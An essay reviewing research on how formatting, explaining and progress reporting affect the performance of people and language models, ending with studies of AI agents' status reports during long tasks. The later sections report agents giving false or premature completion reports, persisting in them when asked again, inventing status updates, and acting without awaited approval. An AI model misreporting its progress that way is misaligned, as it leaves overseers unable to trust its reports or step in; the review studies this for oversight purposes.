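If models lose accuracy because they solve and format at once, separating the two steps should help. In 2024, Tam and colleagues had models answer in free text and then convert the answer to the required format. For most models, accuracy was nearly the same as with free text alone.

Lee and colleagues tested the same idea with two separate calls to the model. The first contained only the problem, and the second asked for the answer in the required structure. In 42 of 72 combinations, accuracy was significantly higher than when the model did both at once, and in 2 it was significantly lower. Fan used a single response in which the model first solved the problem in its own way and then filled in a form.

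The table shows each model's change from its free-text score, in percentage points. The figures for Fan's models come from the hard maths problems, and those for Lee and colleagues' models are averages over maths, science and logic. The share recovered is the improvement from solving before formatting, divided by the original loss.

| Model | Study | Solving and formatting at once | Solving first | Share of loss recovered |
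|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fan | −35 | −7 | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | Fan | −22 | −3 | 87% |
| GPT-4o | Fan | −11 | +5 | Over 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Fan | +1 | +3 | No loss to recover |
| Qwen3-32B | Lee and colleagues | −7 | +1 | Over 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Lee and colleagues | −8 | +2 | Over 100% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Lee and colleagues | −2 | +4 | Over 100% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Lee and colleagues | −5 | +2 | Over 100% |
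| SmolLM3-3B | Lee and colleagues | −4 | +2 | Over 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Lee and colleagues | −5 | 0 | About 90% |

Formatting alone is unlikely to improve an answer, so the recoveries above 100% need another explanation. The second call gives the model another look at the problem and may let it finish an incomplete answer or state an ambiguous one clearly. Fan suspects the two-phase instructions helped GPT-4o organise its work.

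Fan's figures may also overstate the benefit of delaying the form until after solving, because the form in the second phase was much shorter than the original, with only three main fields. When Haiku filled in a form of about that size while solving, it scored 86.0%, the same as its free-text score in that batch. Shortening the form could therefore account for Haiku's entire recovery. The evidence for the delay itself is stronger with GPT-4o mini, which lost 12 points when it filled in the short form while solving and only 3 when it solved first. The two-call experiment by Lee and colleagues tests the delay more cleanly because the required structure stayed the same.

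Writing tasks benefit less from separate calls for solving and formatting. Judging by the scores Lee and colleagues report, two calls recovered between 38% and 93% of the quality lost on the LaTeX tasks, depending on the model. To convert an essay, the model has to write it all out again, which gives it many more chances to make the text worse than copying a number into a field does.

Reasoning models can get a similar benefit from a single call, because they write working text before the structured answer. When Lee and colleagues switched this text on, most of the accuracy loss on reasoning tasks disappeared, although accuracy got significantly worse in 11 of 72 combinations, against 2 with separate calls. Fan found that the gap for Opus 4.7 on AIME narrowed from 5.3 points to 2.3. Most of the losses above come from tests with the working text switched off, so they probably overstate the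 loss an operator would see from a current reasoning model with it switched on.

When a second call to the model is too slow, an operator can put a free-text reasoning field before each structured entry. *Prove What You Can* (2026) did this in a system for checking logical arguments. The system's accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary step-by-step reasoning on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. The two methods differed in more than format, so this shows only that a system can use a detailed structure and still get good results.

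Lee and colleagues report that separate calls for solving and formatting use roughly twice as many tokens and take longer. An operator can also have one model solve the task and another translate the solution for the reader. Neither arrangement helps with tasks where reasoning in words is itself harmful, because the model still reasons in words in the first step.

Formatting second also means that the report is written after the work instead of during it, so an overseer can't use it to stop a bad plan before the agent carries it out. Lee et al. and Fan scored the answers and the prose but didn't check whether the entries under "approach" or "verification" matched what the model had done.

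## Putting a thought process into words

Workers who solve a problem first and format the answer second don't have to fill in a form while solving it, but they may still have to explain their thinking as they go. If explaining changes how people and models think, letting them explain in free text won't prevent that. Psychologists studied this question decades ago because they wanted to use people's accounts of their thinking as evidence, and needed to know whether asking for an account changed the thinking.

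### Voicing a thought and explaining it

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that it depends on what people have to say. They distinguished three levels.

At Level 1, people say aloud words that are already in their heads. Someone adding up a bill mutters "fourteen, carry the one". At Level 2, the thought isn't in words yet, so people have to translate it. Someone working out whether a sofa will fit through a door pictures the sofa turning and says "tip it on its end". Translating takes a moment but doesn't change what the person attends to.

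At Level 3, people have to report something they wouldn't otherwise have attended to, or search their thoughts for ones of a particular kind. In one of Ericsson and Simon's examples, a driver must call out every traffic hazard, and has to keep checking whether each thing on the road is one. Requests for reasons usually belong at Level 3 too, because people often act without a reason in mind and have to work one out when asked.

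Ericsson and Simon concluded that talking changes a person's thinking only at Level 3, where people have to explain their thoughts or report things they wouldn't otherwise attend to. Most reporting requirements are at that level. An insurer wants a doctor's reasons for a diagnosis, not a record of the thoughts that led to it. An agent asked to report its progress has to make an estimate it might never have made otherwise.

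Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, tested the distinction by combining the results of 94 studies, which had nearly 3,500 participants in total. The studies compared people who reported their thoughts during a task with people who did the same task in silence. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance, whether or not the task was mainly visual. The average correlation was −0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than the silent group. All kinds of reporting tended to slow people down.

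So explaining does change thinking, as Ericsson and Simon expected, but on average the change is an improvement. This is strong evidence against any general claim that people get worse at a task when they have to explain themselves.

People who explain also take longer, however, and some of their improvement may come from the extra time. MeasuringU, a firm that researches how people use websites, found that participants who thought aloud took about 20% longer on the same task, with little effect on its other measures. They were also about twice as likely to drop out. If the people who struggle most are more likely to leave, the results will understate the harm of thinking aloud.

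An average over 94 studies is also a poor guide to any particular task, and psychologists have found several tasks that people do worse when they put things into words.

### Describing a face before a lineup

The best-known case is verbal overshadowing, in which describing something makes a person worse at recognising it. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler reported it in 1990. Their participants watched a video of a bank robbery, and some then wrote a description of the robber. In one experiment, those who wrote the description picked the robber out of a photo lineup 25 percentage points less often than those who did an unrelated writing task.

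The result bears on police work, since officers routinely ask witnesses for a description. But the original experiments were small, and later ones tended to find weaker effects. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) therefore repeated the work in 31 laboratories for *Registered replication report*, using a procedure Schooler helped design.

Participants watched the original 44-second video. For five minutes they either described the robber, covering "all of his different facial features", or listed countries and capitals. They also did a crossword for 20 minutes. Then they saw eight faces and could choose one or say the robber was not among them.

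The organisers made a useful mistake in the procedure. They had meant the crossword to come before the description, as in the best-known version of the original, but they wrote the instructions the other way round. One of the laboratories noticed, and before anyone had analysed the first results, the organisers decided to repeat the experiment in the intended order. Twenty-two laboratories took part in the repeat. The table shows how many percentage points less often people identified the robber if they had described him.

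| When people wrote the description | Original loss | Loss in the replication | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the video, with a gap before the lineup | 22 | 4.0 | 0.9 to 7.2 |
| After 20 minutes, just before the lineup | 25 | 16.3 | 12.1 to 20.5 |

The effect is real, and it is large when the tasks come in the second order, where all 22 laboratories found a loss. In the first order, the loss is so small that no single laboratory could have distinguished it from zero. If the 31 laboratories had published separately, their papers would have looked like 31 failures to replicate.

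The experiments can't show which delay matters, because swapping the tasks changed both the time between seeing the robber and describing him and the time between describing him and seeing the lineup. If the harm comes from describing someone just before the lineup, most real witnesses are safe, because the police rarely hold a lineup minutes after taking a statement. But if it comes from describing a face after the memory has begun to fade, most are at risk, because witnesses rarely give a description straight away.

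The description also may not have damaged the memory at all. Among people who failed to identify the robber, those who had described him were less likely to pick an innocent person (by 11.5 percentage points in the first experiment and 15.5 in the second) and more likely to answer that he wasn't there. Struggling to describe a face for five minutes may make people doubt that they remember it and answer more cautiously. The robber was in every lineup, so caution could only lower their scores. In a lineup without the culprit, the same caution would protect an innocent suspect. Alogna and colleagues call for experiments with both kinds of lineup to test whether describing a face damages memory or only makes people more cautious.

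Ericsson (2002) uses the older theory to explain verbal overshadowing. The procedures that leave thinking undisturbed let people voice their thoughts freely, whereas witnesses in these experiments had to keep producing details for five minutes. Most people don't recognise a face by listing its features, so witnesses had to use information that they would not otherwise have used.

### Giving reasons for a preference

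Tastes are also hard to describe. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to taste strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Before rating the jams themselves, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their degree subject. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, students' rankings correlated with the experts' at 0.55 for those who wrote about their degree and 0.11 for those who explained their taste in jam.

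In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who look for reasons may settle on whatever is easy to name, such as how chunky a jam is, and then give it too much weight. They suggest that people who evaluate every attribute find something good and something bad in each option, so the options start to look alike.

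The jam experiment doesn't prove that people can think too much, though it has become famous as proof. The MIT Press Reader article, an extract from a book that is sceptical of unconscious decision-making, raises several objections. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have forgotten or mixed up the tastes. In an early version, five students gave their reasons after each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts', though five people are too few to show much. Students' ratings also closely matched their stated reasons, but they may have adjusted the ratings to fit because they expected the researchers to check for consistency.

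A more basic problem is that a student who disagrees with an expert about jam hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used a better standard by measuring whether people stayed happy with what they chose. Students picked a poster to take home. Those who first had to think about their reasons chose a different kind of poster from the others, and weeks later they were less satisfied with it.

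Other attempts to find this kind of harm have failed. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, asked some people for reasons before they rated a set of options and found no significant differences between the groups. Nobody seems to have rerun the jam experiment on the scale of the face replication, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

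McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, come closest to explaining why the results vary. They had people give reasons for their judgements on two tasks, one they classed as intuitive and the other as analytic, and scored the judgements on both objectively. Giving reasons made people worse at the intuitive task and better at the analytic one. If that holds in general, whether explanations harm judgement depends on the kind of task, so it would be useful to know which tasks are intuitive and which are analytic.

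### Six tasks for language models

Language models let researchers test this on many tasks at once. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) took six kinds of task on which psychologists had reported that verbal thinking harms people's performance. They built much larger versions and gave them to models with and without an instruction to reason before answering. For an ordinary chat model, that instruction works much like a requirement to explain a decision before making it.

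Performance clearly dropped on three of the tasks. In the first, the model saw 15 strings of letters that all followed the same hidden rules, and had to judge whether a new string followed them too. People can learn to do this fairly well without being able to state the rules. The researchers made each incorrect string by changing one letter of a correct one.

In the second task, the model saw a face and had to find another picture of the same person among five. Liu and colleagues generated the pictures so that all the faces in a problem matched the same description of race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair. A model that reduced the face to that description could not tell which of the five pictures was correct.

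In the third task, models sorted ten vehicles into two groups, going through the list repeatedly with feedback after each guess. One feature indicated the right group for eight of them. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, so a model that remembered each plate's group could get all ten right.

The table shows accuracy on the first two tasks and the average number of passes needed on the third, where fewer is better. Guessing would score 50% on the strings and 20% on the faces.

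| Model | Strings: direct answer | Strings: reasoning first | Faces: direct answer | Faces: reasoning first | Vehicles: direct answer | Vehicles: reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 29.6% | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | 97.8% | 94.8% | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 54.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
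| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The losses vary a lot between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nothing on the strings and only 3 points on the faces, which it matched almost perfectly without reasoning. Two open models also scored lower on faces with reasoning, but they were below the guessing rate even without it, so their results mean little.

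The most quoted figure from the paper, a loss of 36.3 points, is the least reliable. It compares OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that scored 57.7% on a sample of the string problems, with GPT-4o, which scored 94.0% on the same sample when answering directly. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o as a stand-in because they couldn't switch off o1-preview's reasoning, but the two models differ in other ways too. GPT-4o also scored only 87.5% on the full set, which suggests that the sample was unusually easy for it. The loss of 23.1 points when GPT-4o reasoned instead of answering directly is a much better estimate, because it compares the model with itself on all 4,400 problems.

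The o1-preview result isn't a reporting cost either, because that model's reasoning is working text, not an explanation that somebody asked for.

The vehicle task best shows how the harm comes about. Without reasoning, GPT-4o sorted all ten vehicles correctly by the second or third pass. With reasoning, it was still stuck at eight after 15 passes, the same score it would get by following the rule that works for 80% of vehicles. The model apparently found this rule and kept returning to it, neglecting the earlier feedback, which contained every correct answer. Reasoning did no harm when Liu and colleagues firmly told the models to match licence plates. On the string task, hints about better ways to reason helped only slightly.

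In the original human experiment, participants who had to explain why a vehicle belonged to its group also took longer to learn the list, because they looked for a general rule and kept running into exceptions. The set-ups differ slightly, since people explained after hearing the right answer and the models reasoned before guessing.

### Three tasks where the models did not share the weakness

On the other three tasks, reasoning first sometimes helped, sometimes hurt and often made little difference.

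One task was to judge whether two statements contradicted each other, for example "if A then always B" and "A, but not B". People become worse at spotting the contradiction after trying to explain how both statements could be true. When GPT-4o reasoned, its accuracy rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of statements and from 51.4% to 94.3% on another. Llama 3.1 70B also improved greatly. Liu and colleagues point out that the human participants had no training in logic, while the models had learned from a great deal of it. But Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which had done fairly well without reasoning, lost between about 4 and 8 points on the same sets. The models that gained most had started close to guessing, so they had little room to get worse.

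Another task involved tilting two cups and judging when the water would reach the rim. People do better at this if they imagine the movement than if they reason about it in words. For the models, reasoning made no significant difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have no experience of moving cups for verbal reasoning to interfere with. That may be right, but with only 100 problems the test could easily have missed a moderate drop in performance. One model's score fell from 39% to 31%, and even that could have been due to chance.

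In the last task, models chose the best of four apartments from a long list of their good and bad points. Reasoning raised accuracy by 10 to 14 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 1 to 15 for Claude 3 Opus, depending on how close the options were. GPT-4o improved only when the best apartment was clearly better. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell sharply, in one case from 42% to 6%, because it often gave no answer after reasoning.

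Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to a difference in memory. People in the original experiment saw 48 statements for four seconds each and had to remember them, while the models could refer to all 320 of their statements and add up the points.

A simpler possibility is that deliberating doesn't harm people on this kind of task either, in which case the models may not differ from people here. The original finding comes from research claiming that people make better complex decisions when something distracts them from thinking. *On making the right choice*, a review and large replication attempt, describes an earlier analysis of 17 such experiments. Only five found a significant benefit from distraction, and those five had the smallest samples. The MIT Press Reader describes a replication with almost 400 participants, in which about 60% chose the best option whether they had deliberated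 or not.

Even with these three tasks included, the psychology literature helped Liu and colleagues find tasks on which step-by-step answers do worse than direct ones. They compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct and step-by-step answers from a review by Sprague and colleagues. None of 100,000 random draws of 50 earlier results had an average loss as large as the one Liu and colleagues found.

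The figures describe models from 2024 and shouldn't be read as estimates for current ones. The experiment also doesn't cover the case that matters most to an overseer today, where a model already reasons before answering and someone separately requires it to explain itself.

### Reasoning that loses track of the instructions

Models can also become less accurate at following instructions. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested models on instructions that a program can check, such as "write at least 400 words" or a ban on commas. For some of the models, the table shows the percentage of these requirements they met.

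| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% |

Of 14 models, 13 did worse on the first test when they reasoned before answering, and all 14 did worse on the second, which had more complicated instructions. But DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost less than a point on the first test. Built-in reasoning also made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2% on the first test and 69.0% on the second with its thinking mode on, compared with 90.6% and 69.8% with it off. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 83.3% on the first test, 1.9 points below DeepSeek-V3, though the two models were trained differently.

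Li, Yu and colleagues read the answers to see what had gone wrong. Reasoning helped with awkward mechanical requirements, like producing valid JSON or using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on planning the content and overlooked a simple length limit, or when it added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English explanation in an answer meant to be entirely in another language.

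The researchers also measured how strongly the models drew on the requirements in the prompt while writing their answers. The models drew on them less after reasoning, which may explain part of the loss.

Longer reasoning seems to make the problem worse. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), researchers made a small reasoning model keep thinking when it would otherwise have stopped, and it followed instructions less well as its reasoning grew longer. One explanation is that longer reasoning puts more distance between the instructions and the answer. Repeating the instructions after the reasoning improved compliance but modestly reduced accuracy on the problems.

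One remedy in *When Thinking Fails* is a separate classifier that decides whether a request needs reasoning. It raised Claude 3.5 Haiku from 79.5% to 85.8% and Llama 3 8B from 59.0% to 69.7%, recovering most of what each had lost. Letting the model check its draft worked better for some of the stronger models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 87.6% this way, slightly above its score without reasoning.

It would be worse for oversight if an agent that had to explain itself forgot a restriction on its actions, such as an instruction to leave a certain file alone. How well a model follows rules about word counts and commas is only a rough guide to whether that would happen.

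### Can anyone predict which tasks will suffer?

Written reasoning helps on many tasks. For models, the review by Sprague and colleagues found that the gains come mainly from maths and other work with symbols, where each step depends on the last. People benefit on similar tasks. Those who deliberate longer are more likely to answer correctly when a question has a tempting wrong answer. Students who explain material to themselves tend to learn it better, and people who explain what they observe are better at discovering broad patterns, as Liu and colleagues note. Looking for broad patterns is also what made people do worse with the vehicles.

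This suggests that explaining does harm when a skill is hard to put into words and the worker relies on the words anyway. We can check this rule against the cases above.

| Task | Easy to put into words? | Effect of explaining or reasoning first | Does the rule fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a face | No | Harm in people and models | Yes |
| Judging strings with hidden rules | No | Harm in people and most models | Yes |
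| Rating jam | No | Harm in people, on thin evidence | Yes |
| Tilting cups | No | Harm in people, no clear effect in models | Partly |
| Spotting contradictions | Yes | Harm in people, large gains in some models | Partly |
| Choosing an apartment | Yes | Doubtful harm in people, gains in most models | Mostly |
| Sorting vehicles with exceptions | Yes | Harm in people and models | No |
| Keeping to a word limit | Yes | Harm in most models | No |

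The rule fits the results for faces, strings and jam. It also fits the cups result if we add that a worker can't lose a skill it never had. It doesn't fit the results for vehicles and word limits, because both tasks are easy to put into words. The models could have written "This plate goes in group A" or "stop at 400 words", but they wrote about something else.

A better rule is that explaining does harm when it draws the worker towards less useful information than they would otherwise have used. A face is hard to put into words, so a witness who describes one ends up with a list of features. A model that has to explain its reasoning about the vehicles looks for a general pattern and stops consulting the plates. Ericsson and Simon proposed something close to this rule in 1980, when they tied changes in thinking to requests for information that people wouldn't otherwise attend to. The rule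 also accounts for the benefits of explaining, since a student who has to explain a proof may notice a gap they would otherwise have missed.

The evidence better supports the second half of the original rule, about relying on the words. In the jam experiment, students' ratings followed their stated reasons. The witnesses did much better when a 20-minute crossword separated the description from the lineup, and the people with posters later regretted choices based on their reasons. Perhaps the effect of the words fades with time and the original impression returns, although the two delays in the lineup experiments make this hard to confirm. The effect doesn't fade this way for a language model within a single task, because its explanation stays in the text it reads before each new word.

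The better rule is much easier to apply after an experiment than before it. Few people would have guessed beforehand that a capable model would ignore a licence plate. An operator who wants to know whether explanations harm a particular task will usually have to run the task with and without them and compare the results.

Where that isn't possible, having workers explain a decision only after making it offers some protection, because the explanation can't change a decision already made. In the human experiment on contradictions, people who gave their verdict first did significantly better than people who explained first. But deciding first also loses any benefit the explanation would have brought to the decision. It would have helped GPT-4o on the vehicles but hurt it badly on the contradictions, where its immediate answers were barely better than chance.

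## Progress reports by AI agents during long tasks

An agent fixing a customer's phone line or a piece of software may take dozens of steps, and an overseer who wants to follow its progress will ask for reports along the way. Even when the agent explains a decision only after making it, the explanation can still change its next decision.

### How a report gets back into the task

An agent's report stays in the text the agent reads as it continues working, and some agents also save reports for later sessions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives developers a sample notes file from a coding agent's third session. The file includes a list of finished fixes, a failing test to investigate next, and a reminder not to remove tests. If the test were wrongly listed as passing, the agent might never look at it in a later session.

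The surrounding software may also use the report to decide whether to continue. Wang and colleagues checked how 17 widely used agent frameworks make that decision. Thirteen relied on the model's output, three relied on the software's own record of the task, and the documentation for the last one was unclear. The most common rule is to stop as soon as the model replies without calling a tool. A few frameworks look for a set phrase or a call to a special "finish" tool.

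A status update can end the task if the software treats any message without a tool call as the final answer. For example, a coding agent might write "The login page works now, so I'll run the tests next" and stop there because it called no tool. The OpenHands framework records such a run as finished, although it has a separate status for agents that get stuck.

A model can also declare success too early. In one telecom task, the customer needed an internet speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5, signalled that it was done, and the software stopped.

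### Estimating progress in an online shop

Ma and colleagues tested whether estimating its progress helps an agent choose its next action. They used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which an agent must find and buy a product that matches a request. Each agent attempted the same 256 tasks, with at most 30 actions per task.

Before each action, one call to the model produced a percentage estimate and a short reason. The researchers added both to the prompt for a separate call, which chose the action. The model wrote the estimate and the action in separate answers, so competition for space in a single answer can't explain any loss.

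In another version, the model saw two examples of successful shopping runs before making each estimate. The same model had annotated these examples with progress percentages after seeing how the runs ended. A control version kept the examples but replaced the annotations with random percentages and invented reasons. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Set-up | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | GPT-5.1 |
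|---|---|---|
| No progress estimate | 57.4% | 42.8% |
| Estimate before each action | 53.5% | 36.3% |
| Estimate guided by examples with random annotations | 57.8% | 45.3% |
| Estimate guided by examples annotated in hindsight | 59.6% | 47.3% |

One pair of runs shows how a progress estimate can go wrong. After both agents had taken the same actions and seen the same pages, the one without examples put its progress at 80% and treated a colour as already selected, while the one with annotated examples put its progress at 45% and described the colour as available. The two agents ended up making different purchases.

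In another control without examples, Ma and colleagues drew a random percentage at each step and had the model justify it in writing. Success again fell below the baseline for both models. Baseless estimates therefore seem to mislead the agent, although the extra text may do some of the harm by itself.

It's less clear that hindsight fixes the problem. Most of the recovery also occurred with random annotations, and accurate ones added only about two more points for each model, or roughly five tasks out of 256. The examples may help mainly by showing what a successful run looks like.

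A difference in the information the model used could also explain part of the recovery. Without examples, the model based each estimate on the full history, including its earlier estimates, so one mistake could easily carry over into the next. With examples, it saw only the request, the current page and the examples.

Among smaller models, asking for estimates raised one Qwen model's success rate from 12.5% to 16.4% but lowered a larger Qwen model's from 14.1% to 10.9%. Random percentages in place of the estimates gave almost the same results, 16.4% and 10.2%, so the content of the estimates hardly mattered here.

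Training can change how estimating progress affects an agent's work. When Ma and colleagues trained three Qwen models on WebShop by trial and error, the models did 2.9 to 7.3 points better on average if they had to estimate their progress. On household tasks, however, the smallest model did 5.9 points worse with estimates. Training results also vary by chance, and over three training runs with estimates, the smallest model's success rate on WebShop had a standard deviation of 8.7 points, which is larger than any of these effects.

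The paper's full training method also has the agent reassess each step once it knows the outcome. This raised average success on WebShop by another 5.8 to 11.6 points over training with estimates alone. Ma and colleagues also report that the reassessments separated successful runs from failed ones far better than the ordinary estimates, which were nearly the same for both. But the agent knew the outcome when it reassessed the steps, so this doesn't show that it had become better at judging its progress during a task.

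### How often agents report the right stage

WebShop has no correct percentage to compare an estimate with, so Wang and colleagues asked for a report they could check. In τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer, they required the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags. The tags showed whether the agent was still gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task.

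Of 11 models that ran the full set of telecom tasks, seven supplied the tag at least 93% of the time and the other four at most 10% of the time. The table shows how often some of those seven gave the correct tag. Either of the two early tags counted as correct before the agent acted, because the logs didn't show which one applied.

| Model | Before acting | During the work | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
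| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

The older GPT models were least accurate in the middle of the task, when an overseer could still step in. In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the readable wrong tags were for a stage the agent had already left, and the rest were premature reports of completion.

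GPT-6 Astra had the opposite weakness, but some of its errors look sensible. The benchmark counted a task as complete once the customer's phone settings were right, even if the customer hadn't confirmed that the problem was gone. In the cases it didn't pass to a human, Astra reported completion only after the customer indicated that the problem was solved. Many overseers would prefer an agent that waits, although Wang and colleagues can't establish that caution caused the pattern.

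The figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol also depend on a correction. Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, so the software at first recognised none of its tags and scored it at 0% throughout. The table gives its accuracy with the wrapper removed. A live system that required the tag would have treated all of those reports as invalid.

An agent looked much more accurate in an earlier experiment by Bishop and colleagues (2024), which Wang and colleagues describe. The agent operated apps and estimated its progress at every step. Human reviewers judged 87.4% of its progress estimates and 97.3% of its completion estimates correct. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks and the standard of correctness both differed.

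The τ²-bench experiment measures the accuracy of reports but not whether writing them degrades the work, because Wang and colleagues didn't compare success on these tasks with and without the tag.

### Why reminders did not close the gap

Researchers can't choose when a report falls due in a live conversation, so Wang and colleagues wrote 12 short tasks with fixed histories. In one, a user wants to move a meeting and notify the participants. The agent has just moved the meeting and now has to tell the user what comes next and add a tag showing that work remains.

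In the main test, six of the seven models reported significantly less reliably before the end of the task than at the end, with gaps of 29 to 89 points. Qwen3.5-35B reported correctly 97.9% of the time when the task was finished, but only 2.9% of the time when one step was done and another remained.

Wrong tags were less of a problem here than in the customer-service conversations. More often, the models left out the tag or went straight to the next tool call. Telling them the correct stage made little difference, so the main cause can't be that they failed to recognise it.

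Reminders helped only with forgotten tags. Wang and colleagues placed a reminder immediately before the model's answer and measured its effect at the two points where an action was available or pending. Silent omissions fell from 25.4% to 16.6%, but about half the time models still called a tool instead of reporting, and correct reports rose only from 11.4% to 14.0%. Turning on the models' reasoning didn't solve the problem either.

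Wang and colleagues suggest that reporting competes with continuing the task. An experiment with nine models supports this. The models added a marker 99.0% of the time when it was required only in their last message. When they had to report their status throughout the task, they complied 43.7% of the time if the report was a plain sentence and 57.4% if it was a machine-readable tag. At the final step, compliance was above 97% for all three formats, so the models could produce the reports when no work remained.

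In another test, the task stayed the same, but the researchers removed the tool for the remaining step and told the model that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The models may have taken "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do, which would be reasonable for a worker but would mislead an overseer waiting for the whole task.

Asking again did not correct these mistakes. In 820 follow-up questions about unfinished tasks that models had reported as complete, the models answered "completed" every time. Even with the wrong tag deleted from the history, no model answered correctly in more than 0.6% of cases, so rereading the tag can't be the only reason the error persisted.

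### The cost of a missing marker

Wang and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of reporting on a model's work. They gave nine models the same fixed histories, with prompts that differed only in whether they included the paragraph asking for reports. With the paragraph, the quality of the visible reply showed no clear difference for six models, improved for two and fell by 6.5 points for one. However, the scoring checked single replies for expected words, and a small error in a reply could matter more over a whole task.

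The paragraph also made two of the models less likely to talk to the user. Without it, they replied in words at about half of the mid-task moments when they should have. With it, that share fell by 15.8 percentage points for one model and 10.3 for the other, and they called a tool instead. At some of these moments, the agent should have been waiting for information or approval, so a request for reports could lead an agent to act without permission.

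Eight models each attempted 12 tasks six times with a requirement to report their stage and six times without it. They completed 40.8% of runs with the requirement and 53.8% without it, a difference of 13.0 percentage points (confidence interval 7.1 to 19.4). When reports were required, 22.7% of runs ended because a stage marker was missing, and 1.6% ended because the model claimed completion too early.

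This average combines the effects of the reporting instructions and the stopping rule, and it depends heavily on one model. Qwen3.5-35B completed 51 runs without markers but only 2 of 72 with them. Missing markers ended 69 of those 72 runs. Leaving this model out reduces the difference to 5.2 points. A larger Qwen model completed more runs with markers (50) than without them (32).

A replay of 336 saved runs tested the effect of the stopping rule alone. The agent's messages were the same under both rules, so the effort of reporting couldn't explain any difference in results. The agent finished 114 runs correctly when a missing marker ended the session and 164 when the software checked the state of the task instead, a gain of 14.9 percentage points.

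These runs were separate from those in the main comparison, so I can't simply subtract one figure from the other. Still, the stopping rule alone can cause a loss about as large as the one Wang and colleagues found. Since the request for reports had little effect on most models' replies, I think most of the 13.0 points came from how the software handled missing reports, not from the work of writing them.

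Checking the task's state doesn't guarantee success. In another setup, the software prompted the agent to continue whenever steps remained. Agents completed 81.1% of runs when the prompt also allowed default values for missing details, but only 40.8% when it didn't.

### Status updates in coding agents

Developers of coding agents have run into early stopping too. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* advises developers to remove requests for upfront plans and status updates because these can make the model stop before it has finished. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) also told users of GPT-5-Codex not to ask for preambles, the short messages an agent writes before it acts, but its reason was that the model didn't support them.

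The same guide later limits this advice to older versions and says developers can ask GPT-5.3-Codex and later versions for updates, so the warning may be left over from an earlier model. OpenAI doesn't say how often or why the model stops early, but a rule that ends the run when the model calls no tool would cause this.

An agent may also mistake an old progress note for a final answer. OpenAI's *API deployment checklist* recommends labelling each earlier message as commentary or a final answer when sending the history back to the model. According to OpenAI, the labels help the agent keep going until it has finished.

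Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes a similar problem, in which the model sometimes announces its next step on a complex task and then ends its turn without taking it. The suggested prompt tells the model to check its last paragraph and do any work it has promised there. But Anthropic evidently doesn't regard updates as harmful in themselves. The guide also explains how to get them more often, since users may otherwise see nothing for minutes.

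Giving an agent more duties doesn't always improve its work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* recommends removing instructions that tell the model to verify its work, because it already does this and the extra checks use tokens without improving quality.

Anthropic found that telling Claude Fable 5 to check each progress claim against a tool result almost eliminated invented status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The instruction should also keep some false claims out of the text that guides the agent's later steps.

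### Plans and progress notes as working tools

A written plan can help the agent as well as the overseer. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* recommends one for complex features and major rewrites, partly to give users feedback and partly to guide the model. OpenAI's standard prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex tells the agent to skip the planning tool on roughly the easiest quarter of tasks.

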